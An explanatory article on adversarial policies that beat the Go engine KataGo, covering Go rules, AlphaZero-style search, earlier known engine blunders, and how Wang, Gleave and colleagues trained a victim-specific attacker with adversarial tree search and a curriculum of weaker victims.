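# Adversarial policies that defeat superhuman Go programs

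## Go, Go engines and adversarial play

In Go, an adversarial policy is a strategy that wins by provoking errors from one particular opponent, using only legal moves. The best-studied target is KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program that wins more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings where KataGo is stronger than any human player. Their program loses to human amateurs, including novices.

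### The rules of Go

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the points where the lines of a grid cross. The standard grid is 19 by 19, which makes 361 points. Stones don't move once placed, but they can be captured. Neighbouring stones of one colour (along the lines, not diagonally) form a connected group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, and a lone stone in a corner has two. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and removes all its stones. A group with one liberty left is in atari, and its owner has one move to save it, either by extending it towards new liberties or by capturing some of the surrounding stones.

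Connected stones are captured together, so a group of sixty stones in atari can be captured as easily as a single stone in atari. A group is safe if it has two eyes, which are separate empty spaces that it encloses. The opponent would have to fill both eyes to capture the group, but a stone played on the last empty point of one eye has no liberties and captures nothing while the other eye is open. Most rule sets forbid this move, and under the others, the stone is removed.

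A group with two eyes is alive. A group is dead when its owner can no longer save it against good play, even though its stones are still on the board. When two opposing groups enclose each other and neither has two eyes, they are in a capturing race, which the side with more liberties usually wins. Strong players judge life and death long before any capture, and an engine (a program that plays Go) has to make the same judgment.

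The ko rule forbids a move that recreates an earlier board position. Without it, in some shapes Black could capture a single white stone, White could capture straight back, and the two could repeat this forever. A player who wants to retake must first play somewhere else, preferably making a threat the opponent has to answer. A ko fight in one corner can therefore depend on the threats available in the opposite corner.

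Moving first is an advantage, so White, who moves second, receives compensation points, called komi. Wang and colleagues used a komi of 6.5, where the half point prevents ties. When the players differ in strength, the weaker one takes Black and may place extra stones, called handicap stones, on the board before play starts. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one with two handicap stones. According to the Chinese news site 观察者网, in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), Shin started the deciding game 18.5 points ahead, with a 99% chance of winning. Shin had five hours to think, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds.

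### How a game ends

A player may pass on any turn, and normally does so only when no move gains anything. Two passes in a row end the game. People and programs then score the game differently, which matters for some of the attacks on KataGo.

When a game of Go ends, human players agree on which stones are dead, remove them and count the score. If they cannot agree, they play on until the stones' status is clear, or a referee decides. This saves them from capturing every hopeless stone, and it works because both players usually judge the position the same way.

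Go programs need a scoring rule that doesn't depend on players agreeing which stones are dead. Computer Go commonly uses the Tromp-Taylor rules, which John Tromp sets out in *The game of Go*. After two passes, each player scores one point for each of their stones on the board and one for every empty point from which a path through empty points leads only to their stones. A stone that human players would agree is dead still scores for its owner, and it can prevent the opponent from scoring the empty points around it. Wang and colleagues used a slightly modified version, which first removes enemy stones from inside groups that could not be captured even if their owner passed on every turn. All other dead stones stay on the board, so a player who wants credit for them has to capture them before passing.

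### How an AlphaZero-style engine chooses a move

KataGo follows the design of AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. AlphaZero mastered Go, chess and shogi with a single method and without human games. Both engines consist of a neural network and a search procedure that uses the network.

The network takes a board position as input and has two main outputs. Its policy head gives a probability for each possible next move, including passing, and its value head estimates who will win. The engine can play using the policy head alone, by picking moves from those probabilities, which researchers call playing without search.

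The network plays better with search. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position, adding one position at a time. To add a position, the search walks down the tree from the root. At every step it favours moves that have led to good evaluations so far, as well as moves that the policy head gives a high probability but that it has hardly tried. It chooses the opponent's moves in the same way, from the opponent's side. When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates that position, and the search includes the result in the running average of every position along the path. After a fixed number of walks, the engine usually plays the move whose branch has grown largest.

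The engine's number of visits is the number of positions it examines before a move. Wang and colleagues tested KataGo at settings ranging from no search to ten million visits per move.

Search corrects many of the network's mistakes, because reading a few moves ahead can show that a promising move turns out badly. But the network still directs the search towards some moves and away from others, and it evaluates the positions where the reading stops. If the policy head gives the refuting move a tiny probability and the value head also misjudges the result, the engine may need to search a great deal before it finds the error. The search also uses the engine's own network to predict the opponent's replies, so in effect it assumes that the opponent plays as the engine would.

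### Self-play and its gaps

The training data come from the same search. David Wu, KataGo's creator, describes the process as a loop in the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. The engine plays many games against itself, searching at every move. The network plays better with search than without it, so these games record how a somewhat better player would move. Training then adjusts the policy head to predict the moves that the search preferred, and the value head to predict who won the game. The improved network makes the next round of search stronger.

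Self-play training tends to remove a Go engine's more obvious weaknesses, because they come up in its games against itself. Wang and colleagues point out that idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, which in a game like Go means a way of playing that no opponent can exploit. Real training is far from this ideal. Go has roughly $10^{172}$ possible positions, and perfect play is out of reach, so every engine must have weaknesses somewhere. If neither copy of the engine ever steers towards a certain kind of position, it will hardly appear in the training data, and the network has to extrapolate from more ordinary positions.

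### KataGo

David Wu, an amateur Go player and programmer, released KataGo in February 2019. The name refers to *kata*, the solo forms of karate, because the program practises alone through self-play. Wu, who then worked at the trading firm Jane Street, trained the first version on the firm's computers. Since November 2020, volunteers have supplied the computing power. According to KataGo's training site, 1,520 people had contributed more than 106 million training games by November 2026. Professionals, including the South Korean national team, use KataGo to train and review their games, and several Go websites use it as their standard analysis engine.

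DeepMind had deliberately kept AlphaZero free of tricks specific to any one game. Wu told Go Magic that this left many easy improvements for others to make. AlphaZero's network was convolutional, so each layer computed the values at a point only from nearby points, and information needed many layers to cross the board. Wu added global pooling, which gathers information from the whole board within a single layer. This helps with ko fights, where a threat in a far corner can decide the fight, and with estimating who is ahead. Wu also rebalanced the training data. Each game provides data about good and bad moves at every turn but only one result, so the value head learns more slowly than the policy head unless training compensates.

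KataGo's network also receives information about the position that AlphaZero's network had to learn to compute. These hand-made inputs include the liberties of groups and the stones that an opponent could capture in a ladder, a zigzag chase in which each attacking move puts the fleeing group in atari again. The network also receives the rules in force. During training, the scoring method, ko rule and komi varied from game to game, so the network should have learned to adapt its play to each combination.

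KataGo's network has extra output heads beside the policy and value heads. One predicts the opponent's next move, and another predicts which player will own each point at the end of the game. The engine does not use these two predictions to choose moves. Training on them helps the network learn faster and gives it something to learn from every part of the board, even when the game is lost. Another head predicts which stones are dead, which lets KataGo propose dead stones to human opponents on Go servers. Wang and colleagues put the combined gain in efficiency over earlier engines, such as Facebook's ELF OpenGo, at several orders of magnitude.

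KataGo has changed a good deal since the first attacks in 2022. They targeted its strongest network at the time, a 40-block convolutional network named b40c256-s11840935168. Wang and colleagues call it Latest, and the name is still used although the network is now several generations old. In July 2026 version 1.17.0 became the first official release to support transformers, the type of network behind large language models, in which each point on the board can use information directly from any other. Self-play began switching to transformers on 25 August, and version 1.18.2 followed five days later. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* announced that the game-review service had moved to the strongest of the new networks about a week after their release, with stronger analysis at nearly the same speed and fewer misreadings in complicated fights. According to KataGo's site in September, the transformers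 were probably still weaker than they should be because of training problems. None of this shows whether the 2022 attacks would still work, since better play in ordinary fights is no evidence about positions that an attacker has sought out.

### The attack setting

The attacker (usually called the "adversary" in research papers) is the program or person that plays to exploit a particular engine, called the victim. They play a zero-sum game, in which one side's win is the other's loss. The attacker can place a stone or pass, like any other player, but it cannot otherwise alter the position or interfere with the input to the victim's network.

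The victim's network does not change while the attacker trains or between games, so a trick that works once will generally keep working. A human opponent who had lost a large group in an unusual way would be on guard the next time. The assumption of a fixed victim is realistic in that most people run an engine exactly as its developers released it.

Wang and colleagues give the attacker gray-box access to the victim. It can submit any position to the victim's network and see the outputs, but it cannot read the weights, which are the numbers set during training. With white-box access it could also read the weights, and with black-box access it would see only the moves the victim plays. Anyone who can run a copy of an engine has gray-box access in practice, even if the engine is a commercial product. KataGo's weights are public, so a real attacker could download information that the researchers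 chose not to use.

Game theory has a measure for how vulnerable a fixed player is. Write $u(a, v)$ for the share of games that attacker $a$ wins against victim $v$, and $u^*$ for the share that perfect play would guarantee. The exploitability of the victim is then

$$\max_a u(a, v) - u^*.$$

If the two sides take Black equally often and ties cannot occur, $u^*$ is one half. Nobody can compute the maximum win rate against a victim in a game as large as Go, but the win rate of any known attacker is a lower bound on it. An attacker that wins 97% of its games shows that the victim's exploitability is at least 0.47, out of a possible 0.5.

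An attacker can have a high win rate without exploiting a specific flaw. Someone could train KataGo for another year, or let it search far more deeply than its opponent, and beat the old version by playing better Go. Wang and colleagues therefore report how much compute it takes to train and run the attacker, along with how often it wins. They say a new method that produced a stronger player than KataGo in a fraction of the training time might be an important result, but they would hesitate to call it an attack. They look for a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, in which the attacker beats the victim, the victim beats a third player, and the third player beats the attacker. Here the third player is a human amateur. General strength cannot explain how a program that loses to amateurs defeats an engine that beats professionals, so its wins must come from something particular to that engine.

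There was reason to expect no such circle among players this strong. Wang and colleagues cite an argument by Czarnecki and others that real games like Go become more transitive as skill rises, meaning that the better player beats the worse one more consistently. According to KataGo's site, its developers rate new networks using games among a variety of networks, to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects. But all of those are KataGo networks, so the ratings do not measure how well any of them would do against an opponent trained solely to beat it.

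## Blunders known before the trained attacks

Go programmers knew well before the 2022 attacks that strong engines misplay certain kinds of positions. Wang and colleagues list the known cases, drawing largely on discussions with David Wu. An opponent can reliably win by exploiting a weakness only if it persists when the engine searches deeply, makes the engine lose the game, and can be brought about without following one exact sequence of moves. Every older weakness fails at least one of these conditions, and KataGo's developers had patched several by hand.

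### Ladders, liberties, openings and mirror play

The ladder, a chase in which each side has only one useful move at every step, is often the first tactic a beginner learns. If the fleeing stones run into the edge of the board or into enemy stones, they are lost. If they reach friendly stones, they escape, and the chaser is usually left with a disastrous position. Each step is forced, so people can read a ladder fifty moves ahead. Engines have trouble with ladders because they are long and their outcome depends on stones on the far side of the board. Engines misread them most often early in training and with little search, but some still do so with thousands of visits per move. KataGo avoids the problem through its hand-made ladder input, which ordinary code computes. Wang and colleagues point out that this kind of fix does not help with a flaw that nobody knows about or that is too hard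 to code around.

Engines also occasionally fail to see that one side can capture a group on the next move. The known examples involved very large groups in slightly unusual situations that an intermediate human player would have judged correctly. KataGo's liberty inputs make such errors less likely. Engines were also known to have trouble with groups that loop around and rejoin themselves, but these groups are very rare in normal play, and nobody knew that an opponent could produce them consistently.

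A third weakness is in openings. A joseki is an established sequence of moves in a corner, and one of the most complicated is the Flying Dagger, named after the Chinese professional Mi Yuting. Some variations require an unusual move at a critical moment, and a player who misses it ends up at a disadvantage. KataGo's developers added a large collection of these variations to its training, but other engines still played some of them poorly when Wang and colleagues wrote in 2023. A person who catches an engine this way gains only an opening advantage, and must then keep it for the rest of the game against a much stronger player.

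In mirror Go, one player copies the other's moves, reflected across the board. Engines generally aren't trained against this, but they don't need much training because the game is long and a move that is good for ordinary reasons eventually breaks the symmetry. Wang and colleagues tested a simple program that reflects each move across one diagonal of the board, or across the other diagonal if the move lies on the first. If the reflected point is taken, the program plays the nearest legal point. They ran it against Latest, with an extra rule that stopped Latest from passing too early. The program won very occasionally when Latest played without search.

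### A position built to be misplayed

Wang and colleagues also constructed a board position by hand and published it alongside their attacks. It is Black's turn. A large white group occupies the right side, and columns of black stones would enclose it if they were connected. Two empty points separate neighbouring black groups, and Black can join the groups by playing on either.

Black can always win. White needs both points of a gap between two black groups to break through, so whenever White takes one, Black takes the other and connects the groups. If White plays anywhere else, Black connects any two groups that are still apart. Eventually all the black groups are connected, and Black captures the trapped white group and wins.

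A human player can follow this rule easily, yet when KataGo plays both sides from this position, it loses 40% of the games as Black. Black may go wrong even more often, since White is also KataGo and may miss the refutation. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the position is difficult because Black has to be careful for so many moves. Each reply is simple, but missing one lets White through and loses the game. They compare the position to cliff walking, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which one wrong step sends the learner over the edge.

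The position shows that KataGo can fail at a plan a beginner could carry out. It is little use for beating KataGo, because it looks unlike anything from a real game and KataGo could prevent an opponent from reaching it.

### Two extra stones

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, started from real games instead. They borrowed adversarial examples from image recognition, where a change too small for a person to notice can make a network misclassify a picture. Any change to a Go board is visible, so they looked for places to add one or two stones that wouldn't matter, mostly in territory that already clearly belongs to one side.

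To decide automatically whether a stone matters, they used KataGo with 800 simulations per move (in effect, visits) as an examiner. Let $V(s)$ be the examiner's estimate of the win probability for the player to move in position $s$, and let $s'$ be the position after the change, with the same player to move. The change is acceptable if

$$|V(s) - V(s')| \le 0.1.$$

When Lan and colleagues added two stones, one of each colour, each stone also had to pass this test by itself. An engine counts as misled if it chose a sound move in the original position $s$ but, in the altered position $s'$, chooses one that lowers its chance of winning by at least 0.5. The original move must still be good in $s'$, so that a person can compare the two moves. Because the examiner is also a KataGo engine and the same stones might fool it, they also had it evaluate $s'$ after the move it considered best in $s$.

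An average game had about 600,000 altered positions to check. The method worked backwards from the end of the game and ran the compute-intensive examiner only on positions where the engine's own quick evaluation had shifted a lot. This filter ruled out more than 99% of candidates, and the method was usually over a hundred times faster than checking every position.

In one example, Black can kill a group of white stones with a move on the bottom edge. After Lan and colleagues added two irrelevant stones, KataGo with 50 simulations rescued four of its own stones instead, letting the white group live. The network gave the killing move such a low probability that the search never revealed how good it was.

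Four engines were tested without search on 99 games by professionals and programs. Adding at most two stones misled KataGo's choice of move in 92% of the games. The other three engines, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and the Taiwanese program CGI, were misled in 96% or 97%. KataGo was by far the strongest of the four and the hardest to mislead about moves, but its value head was easier to fool than those of Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

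KataGo became harder to fool only with a fair amount of search. Using 19 of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games, Lan and colleagues could make KataGo blunder in every game at up to 25 simulations and in 68% of them at 50. When they allowed themselves only one stone, the rate fell from 79% at 25 simulations to 21% at 50. They did not measure success rates above 50 simulations. They describe 50 as enough for superhuman play, citing DeepMind's MuZero, but Wang and colleagues estimate that Latest needs about 128 visits to reach that level. The steep drop between 25 and 50 simulations suggests that the attack would be weaker still at 128.

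Three amateurs, ranging from a good club player to a very strong one, reviewed 100 of the examples. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of cases, and agreed on the rest after discussion. They recognised all the engine's new moves as losing mistakes when it had played without search, but could confirm only 70% when it had used search, because search removes the most obvious errors and leaves subtler ones.

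Wang and colleagues object that the altered positions have an unrealistic move history. KataGo's network receives the recent moves along with the board, and the added stones appear as the latest moves. When two stones are added, one appears to be a pointless move that KataGo itself just chose. An attacker who could dictate KataGo's moves would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

Lan and colleagues' own analysis partly supports this objection. They found that the engines rely too heavily on the last move. In the example above, KataGo's network finds the killing move even without search if the history ends with a white move near the fight. When they averaged the network's move probabilities over two orderings of the history, so that different moves came last, the success rate against KataGo without search fell from 84% to 58% with one stone, and from 100% to 89% with up to two.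 The odd history therefore explains part of the effect, but most of the blunders remained after this correction. Lan and colleagues also acknowledge a practical obstacle, which is that they could find positions in which an engine blunders but had no systematic way to steer a game into them.

### A trained attacker against AlphaZero

*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) trained an attacker that has to play the whole game. If the victim never changes, it is part of the attacker's environment, and reinforcement learning can look for the strategy that does best against it, which game theorists call a best response. Training only approximates that strategy. During its search, the attacker takes the victim's replies from the victim's own policy head, as do the later attacks on KataGo.

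The victims were two privately held versions of AlphaZero, each playing with 800 simulations per move. One version's value head was trained on the final results of games, as in the original AlphaZero, and the other's on the network's own evaluations 25 moves later. The second version was clearly stronger, winning about 77% of the games between them. Yet the attacker won roughly 40% of its games against this version, compared with 20% against the weaker one. Neither figure establishes a weakness by itself, since a perfect player would win at least half. But the difference shows that a stronger program can be easier for an attacker to beat.

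The attacker improved greatly when Timbers and colleagues made the task harder in stages. They trained it first against AlphaZero with one simulation, then with 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800. They report a win rate of "around 90%", but their text doesn't specify the search level. Wang and colleagues, citing the plot of the same experiment, give win rates of 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 visits. On those figures, the victim's exploitability is at least 0.4 without search and at least 0.15 at 800 visits. Each experiment used about 128 of Google's TPUv4 chips to play games and four older chips to train the network.

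By the standards of 2022 this was the closest anyone had come to a reliable way of beating a strong Go engine with a trained opponent. It was still hard to interpret, because nobody outside the project could tell how strong the victim was. It had never played a human or KataGo. Wang and colleagues tried to place it by comparing it with programs and players of known strength. They used Elo ratings, a scale on which a gap of 400 points means that the stronger player should win about ten games for each loss. Their estimates for AlphaZero with 800 simulations differ widely:

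| Point of comparison | AlphaZero's estimated lead | Implied strength among humans |
|---|---|---|
| GNU Go, an old open-source program | 2,099 points | about the world's top 300 |
| Pachi, a stronger open-source program, with 100,000 simulations | 1,230 points | about the world's top 100 |
| Pachi with 10,000 simulations | 1,868 points | just below the top player |
| Lee Sedol, through AlphaGo's 2016 match | about 30 points | slightly above Lee Sedol |

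The first three estimates depend on very large rating gaps. A lead of 1,868 points means that Pachi should win about one game in 47,000, so small errors in the scale can change the estimate greatly. The gap is smaller with 100,000 simulations, but Wang and colleagues found no public measurement of Pachi's strength at that setting and had to assume that it was at most a 4-dan amateur.

The comparison with Lee Sedol, the South Korean champion who lost four games out of five to AlphaGo, avoids those gaps but runs through several versions of AlphaGo. It assumes that beating one version by a certain margin predicts results against the others. It also sets AlphaGo's thinking time to one second, although the real match allowed each player two hours plus extra time. Engines get stronger fairly predictably with more time, but there is no reason to expect the same of people, so the estimate is a poor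 guide to how Lee would have fared at that speed.

Timbers and colleagues told Wang and colleagues that they had used DeepMind's original AlphaZero code and that internal tests matched the original training runs. The victim was therefore probably a faithful copy, but this does not show how well AlphaZero plays against people when it is limited to 800 simulations. Wang and colleagues could not settle that with a match against KataGo or a professional because they had no access to the engine.

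## How the attacker is trained

### From simulated robots to Go

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) introduced this kind of attack with pairs of simulated robots that compete in simple games. In one game, a blocker tries to stop a runner from crossing a finish line. The attacker played the blocker against a runner trained through self-play. It learned to lie on the ground in a contorted position and never stand up, and the runner fell over without being touched. The attacker won 86% of the games, compared with 47% for an ordinary blocker, although it had trained for less than 3% as many time steps as the runner.

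To find out why the runner fell, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from it by fixing that part of its input at a typical starting value. The blinded runner did worse against an ordinary blocker but beat the attacker in 99% of games. The attacker had therefore been winning through what the runner saw rather than by getting in its way. Strange behaviour alone was not enough, since a blocker that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time.

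The method depends on the victim staying fixed. Suppose the game is in state $s$, the attacker takes action $a$, and the victim takes action $b$ with probability $\pi_v(b \mid s)$. If $T$ gives the next state, the attacker faces a one-player problem with the transition rule

$$T'(s, a) = T(s, a, b), \qquad b \sim \pi_v(\cdot \mid s).$$

Gleave and colleagues let their attacker see the victim's actions but not the policy that produced them. The attacker therefore could not predict what state would follow each of its own actions, so it could not plan ahead. It learned by trial and error using proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and received a reward only at the end of each game.

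Go is harder to attack because a strong engine has to choose a seriously bad move to lose, and it can use search to check its choice, whereas a robot may lose after a small change in its movements. Wang and colleagues therefore combined Gleave and colleagues' approach with AlphaZero-style training to give their attacker its own search. That search has to predict the victim's replies, so they needed gray-box access to the victim's network. The rules of Go determine the position after any move, and the victim's policy head supplies the probabilities of its replies. Together they give the attacker a usable version of $T'$.

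### Victim-play

Wang and colleagues train their attacker against a frozen copy of the victim, a method they call victim-play. The attacker learns only from positions where it is the attacker's turn, because training on the victim's moves as well would teach it to imitate the victim, when the aim is to exploit it. In self-play, by contrast, the network being trained plays both sides, and the moves of both can serve as training data.

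The attacker learns from these positions in the same way as KataGo. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the main part of the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

$$L = -1.5\,\log q \;-\; \sum_{m} t(m)\log p(m) \;+\; 0.00003\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

The first term trains the value head, and $q$ is the probability that head gave to the actual result. The second term trains the policy head. For each move $m$, $t(m)$ is the target that the search produced, and $p(m)$ is the policy head's probability. The last term discourages large weights $\theta$.

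The attacker's network is small, with 6 blocks of layers and 96 channels, meaning that each layer computes 96 numbers for every point on the board. Latest has 40 blocks and 256 channels, and evaluating it once takes about 48 times as many arithmetic operations. KataGo itself began training with a network the same size as the attacker's, before Wu moved it to larger ones.

The attacker's weights start at random values. Gray-box access rules out copying the victim's weights, and Wang and colleagues also wanted the attacker to explore. An attacker that began as a copy of KataGo might just become a stronger Go player. In a separate run, they started from an early KataGo checkpoint (a saved version of its network) and trained the attacker against defended Latest, which is Latest with a hard-coded rule that stops it from passing too early. This attacker found a different weakness. It learned to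 set up seki, a standoff in which whichever side moves first loses stones. Defended Latest was not allowed to pass, so it had to move first and lost stones. The same attacker lost to Latest without the rule, so the flaw it had found was in the defence, not the network.

A random network loses almost every game at first, so if results were its only feedback, almost every position would have the same label. KataGo's extra output heads still give the network something to learn. Suppose the attacker loses one game by 150 points and another by only 90 because it kept a corner. Both are losses, but the ownership data record which points it held. Wu similarly explains that predicting ownership speeds up KataGo's training because the result alone doesn't show which part of the board the network misjudged. The heads share most of the network's layers, so the policy and value heads can also use what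 the network learns about territory and captures.

Most other settings follow KataGo's. The attacker searches with 600 visits per move, and the finished cyclic attacker gained nothing from searching longer. Each training step uses a batch of 256 positions. Training begins once 250,000 positions are available and uses each position at most four times before waiting for new ones. The games take place on boards from 7 by 7 to 19 by 19, with 35% on the full-size board.

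Wang and colleagues trained the attacker without several features that make KataGo more versatile, such as handicap games and random variation in komi. During training, KataGo searches thoroughly on only about a quarter of its turns so that it can finish more games with the same computing power, but the attacker searches fully on every turn. They also dropped the requirement that a new network win at least 100 of 200 games against the current one before replacing it in self-play. The attacker's training was stable enough without this test.

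The code, *Go Attack*, was published by AlignmentResearch, the code account of FAR AI, a non-profit research institute where several of the researchers worked. It splits training among several programs that run at the same time and share a folder. One or more play games against the victim. Others shuffle the resulting data, train the attacker's network and switch to a harder victim when the attacker is ready. An optional program tests the attacker as it improves. In a later run, the shuffling program crashed, the network trained repeatedly on the same data, and its win rate stayed unstable for about 40 million training steps.

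### The ordinary search rule

The attacker's search modifies the Monte Carlo tree search that KataGo uses. Suppose a walk down KataGo's search tree has reached position $x$, and write $c$ for a position that one legal move can reach from $x$. If it is the searching player's turn at $x$, the walk continues to the $c$ with the highest value of

$$\bar V(c) + \alpha \,\hat\pi(x)[c]\, \frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)} .$$

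The symbols have these meanings:

- $\bar V(c)$ is the average of the network's value estimates over $c$ and all positions below it in the tree, from the searching player's point of view.
- $\hat\pi(x)[c]$ is the probability that the policy head gives to the move from $x$ to $c$.
- $S(x)$ and $S(c)$ are the numbers of positions in the tree at or below $x$ and $c$. For a position that is not in the tree yet, $S$ is zero.
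- $\alpha$ is a constant that sets how much the search explores. Wu's paper uses 1.1.

The first term favors good results so far, and the second is the exploration bonus. On the opponent's turns, the walk goes to the $c$ with the *lowest* value of $\bar V(c)$ minus the same bonus, because a low value for the searching player is good for the opponent.

A move that the search has not tried has no average yet. KataGo gives it the average of the position above it, reduced by a penalty:

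$$\bar V(c) = \bar V(x) - \beta \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{c'} \hat\pi(x)[c']} ,$$

where the sum covers the moves from $x$ that are already in the tree and $\beta$ is usually 0.2. The more of the policy head's probability the search has already covered, the less inclined it is to try something new.

After the search, the engine picks each available move with probability proportional to $S(c)^{1/\tau}$. A low temperature $\tau$ makes it almost always choose the move with the most visits, and a higher temperature makes its choices more varied.

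### Searching against a particular victim

Ordinary search is poor at finding traps because it assumes that the opponent evaluates positions the same way the searching player does. If the attacker's own evaluation accounts for a trap, its search predicts that the victim will avoid it, so the attacker rejects the move that sets it.

Wang and colleagues' adversarial Monte Carlo tree search, or A-MCTS, replaces that part of the rule. In its basic version, A-MCTS-S, the walk chooses a reply at the victim's turns by sampling from the victim's policy head. If the victim's network gives a reply a probability of 90%, about nine walks in ten follow it, however bad it is for the victim. At the attacker's turns the walk maximises

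$$\bar V^{A}(c) + \alpha \,\hat\pi(x)[c]\, \frac{\sqrt{S^{A}(x)-1}}{1+S^{A}(c)} ,$$

where $\hat\pi$ comes from the attacker's own network.

The superscript $A$ means that positions are counted by weight. A position has a weight of 0 if it is the victim's turn and the game continues, and a weight of 1 otherwise. $S^A$ is the total weight at or below a position, and $\bar V^A$ is the weighted average of the value estimates there. The attacker also uses $S^A$ to choose its final move. This weighting fits how the attacker learns. Its network trains only on positions where the attacker is to move, so there is little reason to trust its estimates of the others.

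The published search formulas don't cover the case where a walk has just added a position with the victim to move. Nothing below that position has any weight yet, so computing its weighted average would mean dividing by zero. Anyone reimplementing the search has to handle this case, and a simple solution is to treat the move leading to that position as untried until the walk has reached an attacker position beneath it.

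### A small example

The following tree and its numbers are invented. The attacker can set a trap or play a quiet move, and the search has added seven positions below the current one. A value of 1 means a certain win for the attacker, and 0 means a certain loss.

| Position | To move | Value estimate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | attacker | 0.4 | 1 |
| A: the attacker sets the trap | victim | 0.5 | 0 |
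| A1: the victim ignores the trap | attacker | 0.7 | 1 |
| A2: the victim defends | attacker | 0.1 | 1 |
| A3: the attacker continues from A1 | victim | 0.7 | 0 |
| A4: the victim replies to A3 | attacker | 0.7 | 1 |
| B: the attacker plays the quiet move | victim | 0.3 | 0 |
| B1: the victim replies to B | attacker | 0.3 | 1 |

The weights below A add up to 3, and those below B to 1. With the starting position itself, the total is 5, so the square root in the formula is $\sqrt{5-1} = 2$. The weighted average for A is $(0.7 + 0.1 + 0.7)/3 = 0.5$, and for B it is 0.3. Let the attacker's policy head give the trap a probability of 0.6 and the quiet move 0.4, and let $\alpha = 1$. The scores are then

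$$\text{A: } 0.5 + 0.6 \cdot \tfrac{2}{1+3} = 0.8, \qquad \text{B: } 0.3 + 0.4 \cdot \tfrac{2}{1+1} = 0.7,$$

and the next walk goes to A.

Suppose that on the victim's turn, its policy head gives a probability of 0.9 to ignoring the trap and 0.1 to defending. A-MCTS-S samples from these probabilities, so it usually continues to A1. If the value estimates don't change, the average for A will approach $0.9 \cdot 0.7 + 0.1 \cdot 0.1 = 0.64$, well above the quiet move's 0.3.

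Ordinary search would go the other way. It counts every position, so there are five at or below A, three at or below A1 and one at A2. If the attacker's policy head considers the victim's two replies equally likely, the rule for the opponent's turn gives

$$\text{A1: } 0.7 - 0.5 \cdot \tfrac{2}{1+3} = 0.45, \qquad \text{A2: } 0.1 - 0.5 \cdot \tfrac{2}{1+1} = -0.4 .$$

The walk follows the lower score to A2, where the victim defends. As more walks do the same, the average for A falls towards 0.1, and the search eventually selects the quiet move. A-MCTS-S, by contrast, sets the trap because it predicts that this victim will fall for it. Setting the trap would be a mistake against a human opponent, who would defend.

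### Four ways to predict the victim

A-MCTS-S treats the victim as if it played without search. Wang and colleagues tested two more accurate versions and proposed another:

| Version | Prediction of the victim's reply | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MCTS-S (sample) | Samples from the victim's policy head | Nearly exact for a victim without search, but underestimates one that searches | One evaluation of the victim's network for each position where it is to move |
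| A-MCTS-S++ | Averages the policy head over rotated and reflected boards, as KataGo does | Exact for a victim without search | Up to eight times as much for simulating the victim |
| A-MCTS-R (recursive) | Runs the victim's own search at each of its turns | Exact with matching settings, apart from randomness in the search | Multiplied by the victim's number of visits |
| A-MCTS-VM (victim model, proposed) | Samples from a copy of the victim's network, retrained to predict its moves against the attacker | Possibly better than S, but untested | The same as S during play, plus training the copy |

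The recursive version soon becomes impractical. Against a victim with 4,096 visits, an attacker with 600 visits would need to simulate up to about 2.5 million visits for each move. Wang and colleagues therefore trained their attackers with A-MCTS-S and kept the recursive version for tests, where simulating even part of the victim's search sometimes helped. A-MCTS-S can fail when the attacker is about to win. In some lost games, the attacker could have captured a decisive group but played elsewhere, because its search wrongly predicted that the victim would leave the group undefended for another turn.

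A victim model, trained to predict the victim's moves, might avoid both the heavy computation and the false assumption that the victim doesn't search. Starting it as a copy of the victim's network would require white-box access to the weights. A model that started from random weights would need only the victim's moves, and other researchers have imitated victims this way in simulated control tasks. That took tens of millions of time steps, and Wang and colleagues expect Go to take more.

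*Approximate Exploitability* tested how close a similar method comes to the best possible attack, using two games small enough to calculate that attack exactly, Liar's Dice and a miniature form of poker. An attacker with a neural network found between 86% and 97% of the victims' true exploitability. In a much larger form of poker, the method found 99% against a player that acts at random but only 69% against one that always calls. A failed attack is therefore only weak evidence that the victim is safe.

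### Starting with weaker victims

If a random network played Latest from the start, it would learn very little about how to win. It would lose every game, so its value head would learn to predict a loss in every position. Wu points out that when all moves have the same value, the search divides its visits roughly according to the policy head's probabilities. Since the policy head trains on the outcome of the search, it would mostly learn to reproduce its own probabilities. The extra heads could still learn about territory, but that would not lead the attacker to a winning plan.

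Wang and colleagues trained the attacker with a curriculum, a series of increasingly difficult victims. The weaker victims were earlier versions of KataGo, taken from the checkpoints its developers have published from its whole training history. The attacker moved on to the next victim once its win rate against the current one passed a threshold.

| Attacker and stage | Victim's network | Victim's visits | Win rate needed to move on |
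|---|---|---|---|
| Pass attacker, 6 victims | Checkpoints 127, 200, 300, 400, 469 and 505 (Latest) | No search | 50% |
| Cyclic attacker, first 11 victims | Checkpoints 39, 49, 63, 79, 99, 127, 200, 300, 400, 469 and 505, all with the passing defence | No search | 50% |
| Cyclic attacker, next 17 victims | Defended Latest | From 2 up to 131,072 | 75% |

The pass attacker wins by tricking the engine into ending the game too early. Its curriculum began against checkpoint 127, a version of KataGo from about a quarter of the way through training, whose 20-block network was already far larger than the attacker's. Wang and colleagues started there to save computing time. The checkpoint was probably an easier opponent than it looks, because without search or the passing defence it lost every test game to a program that played random legal moves.

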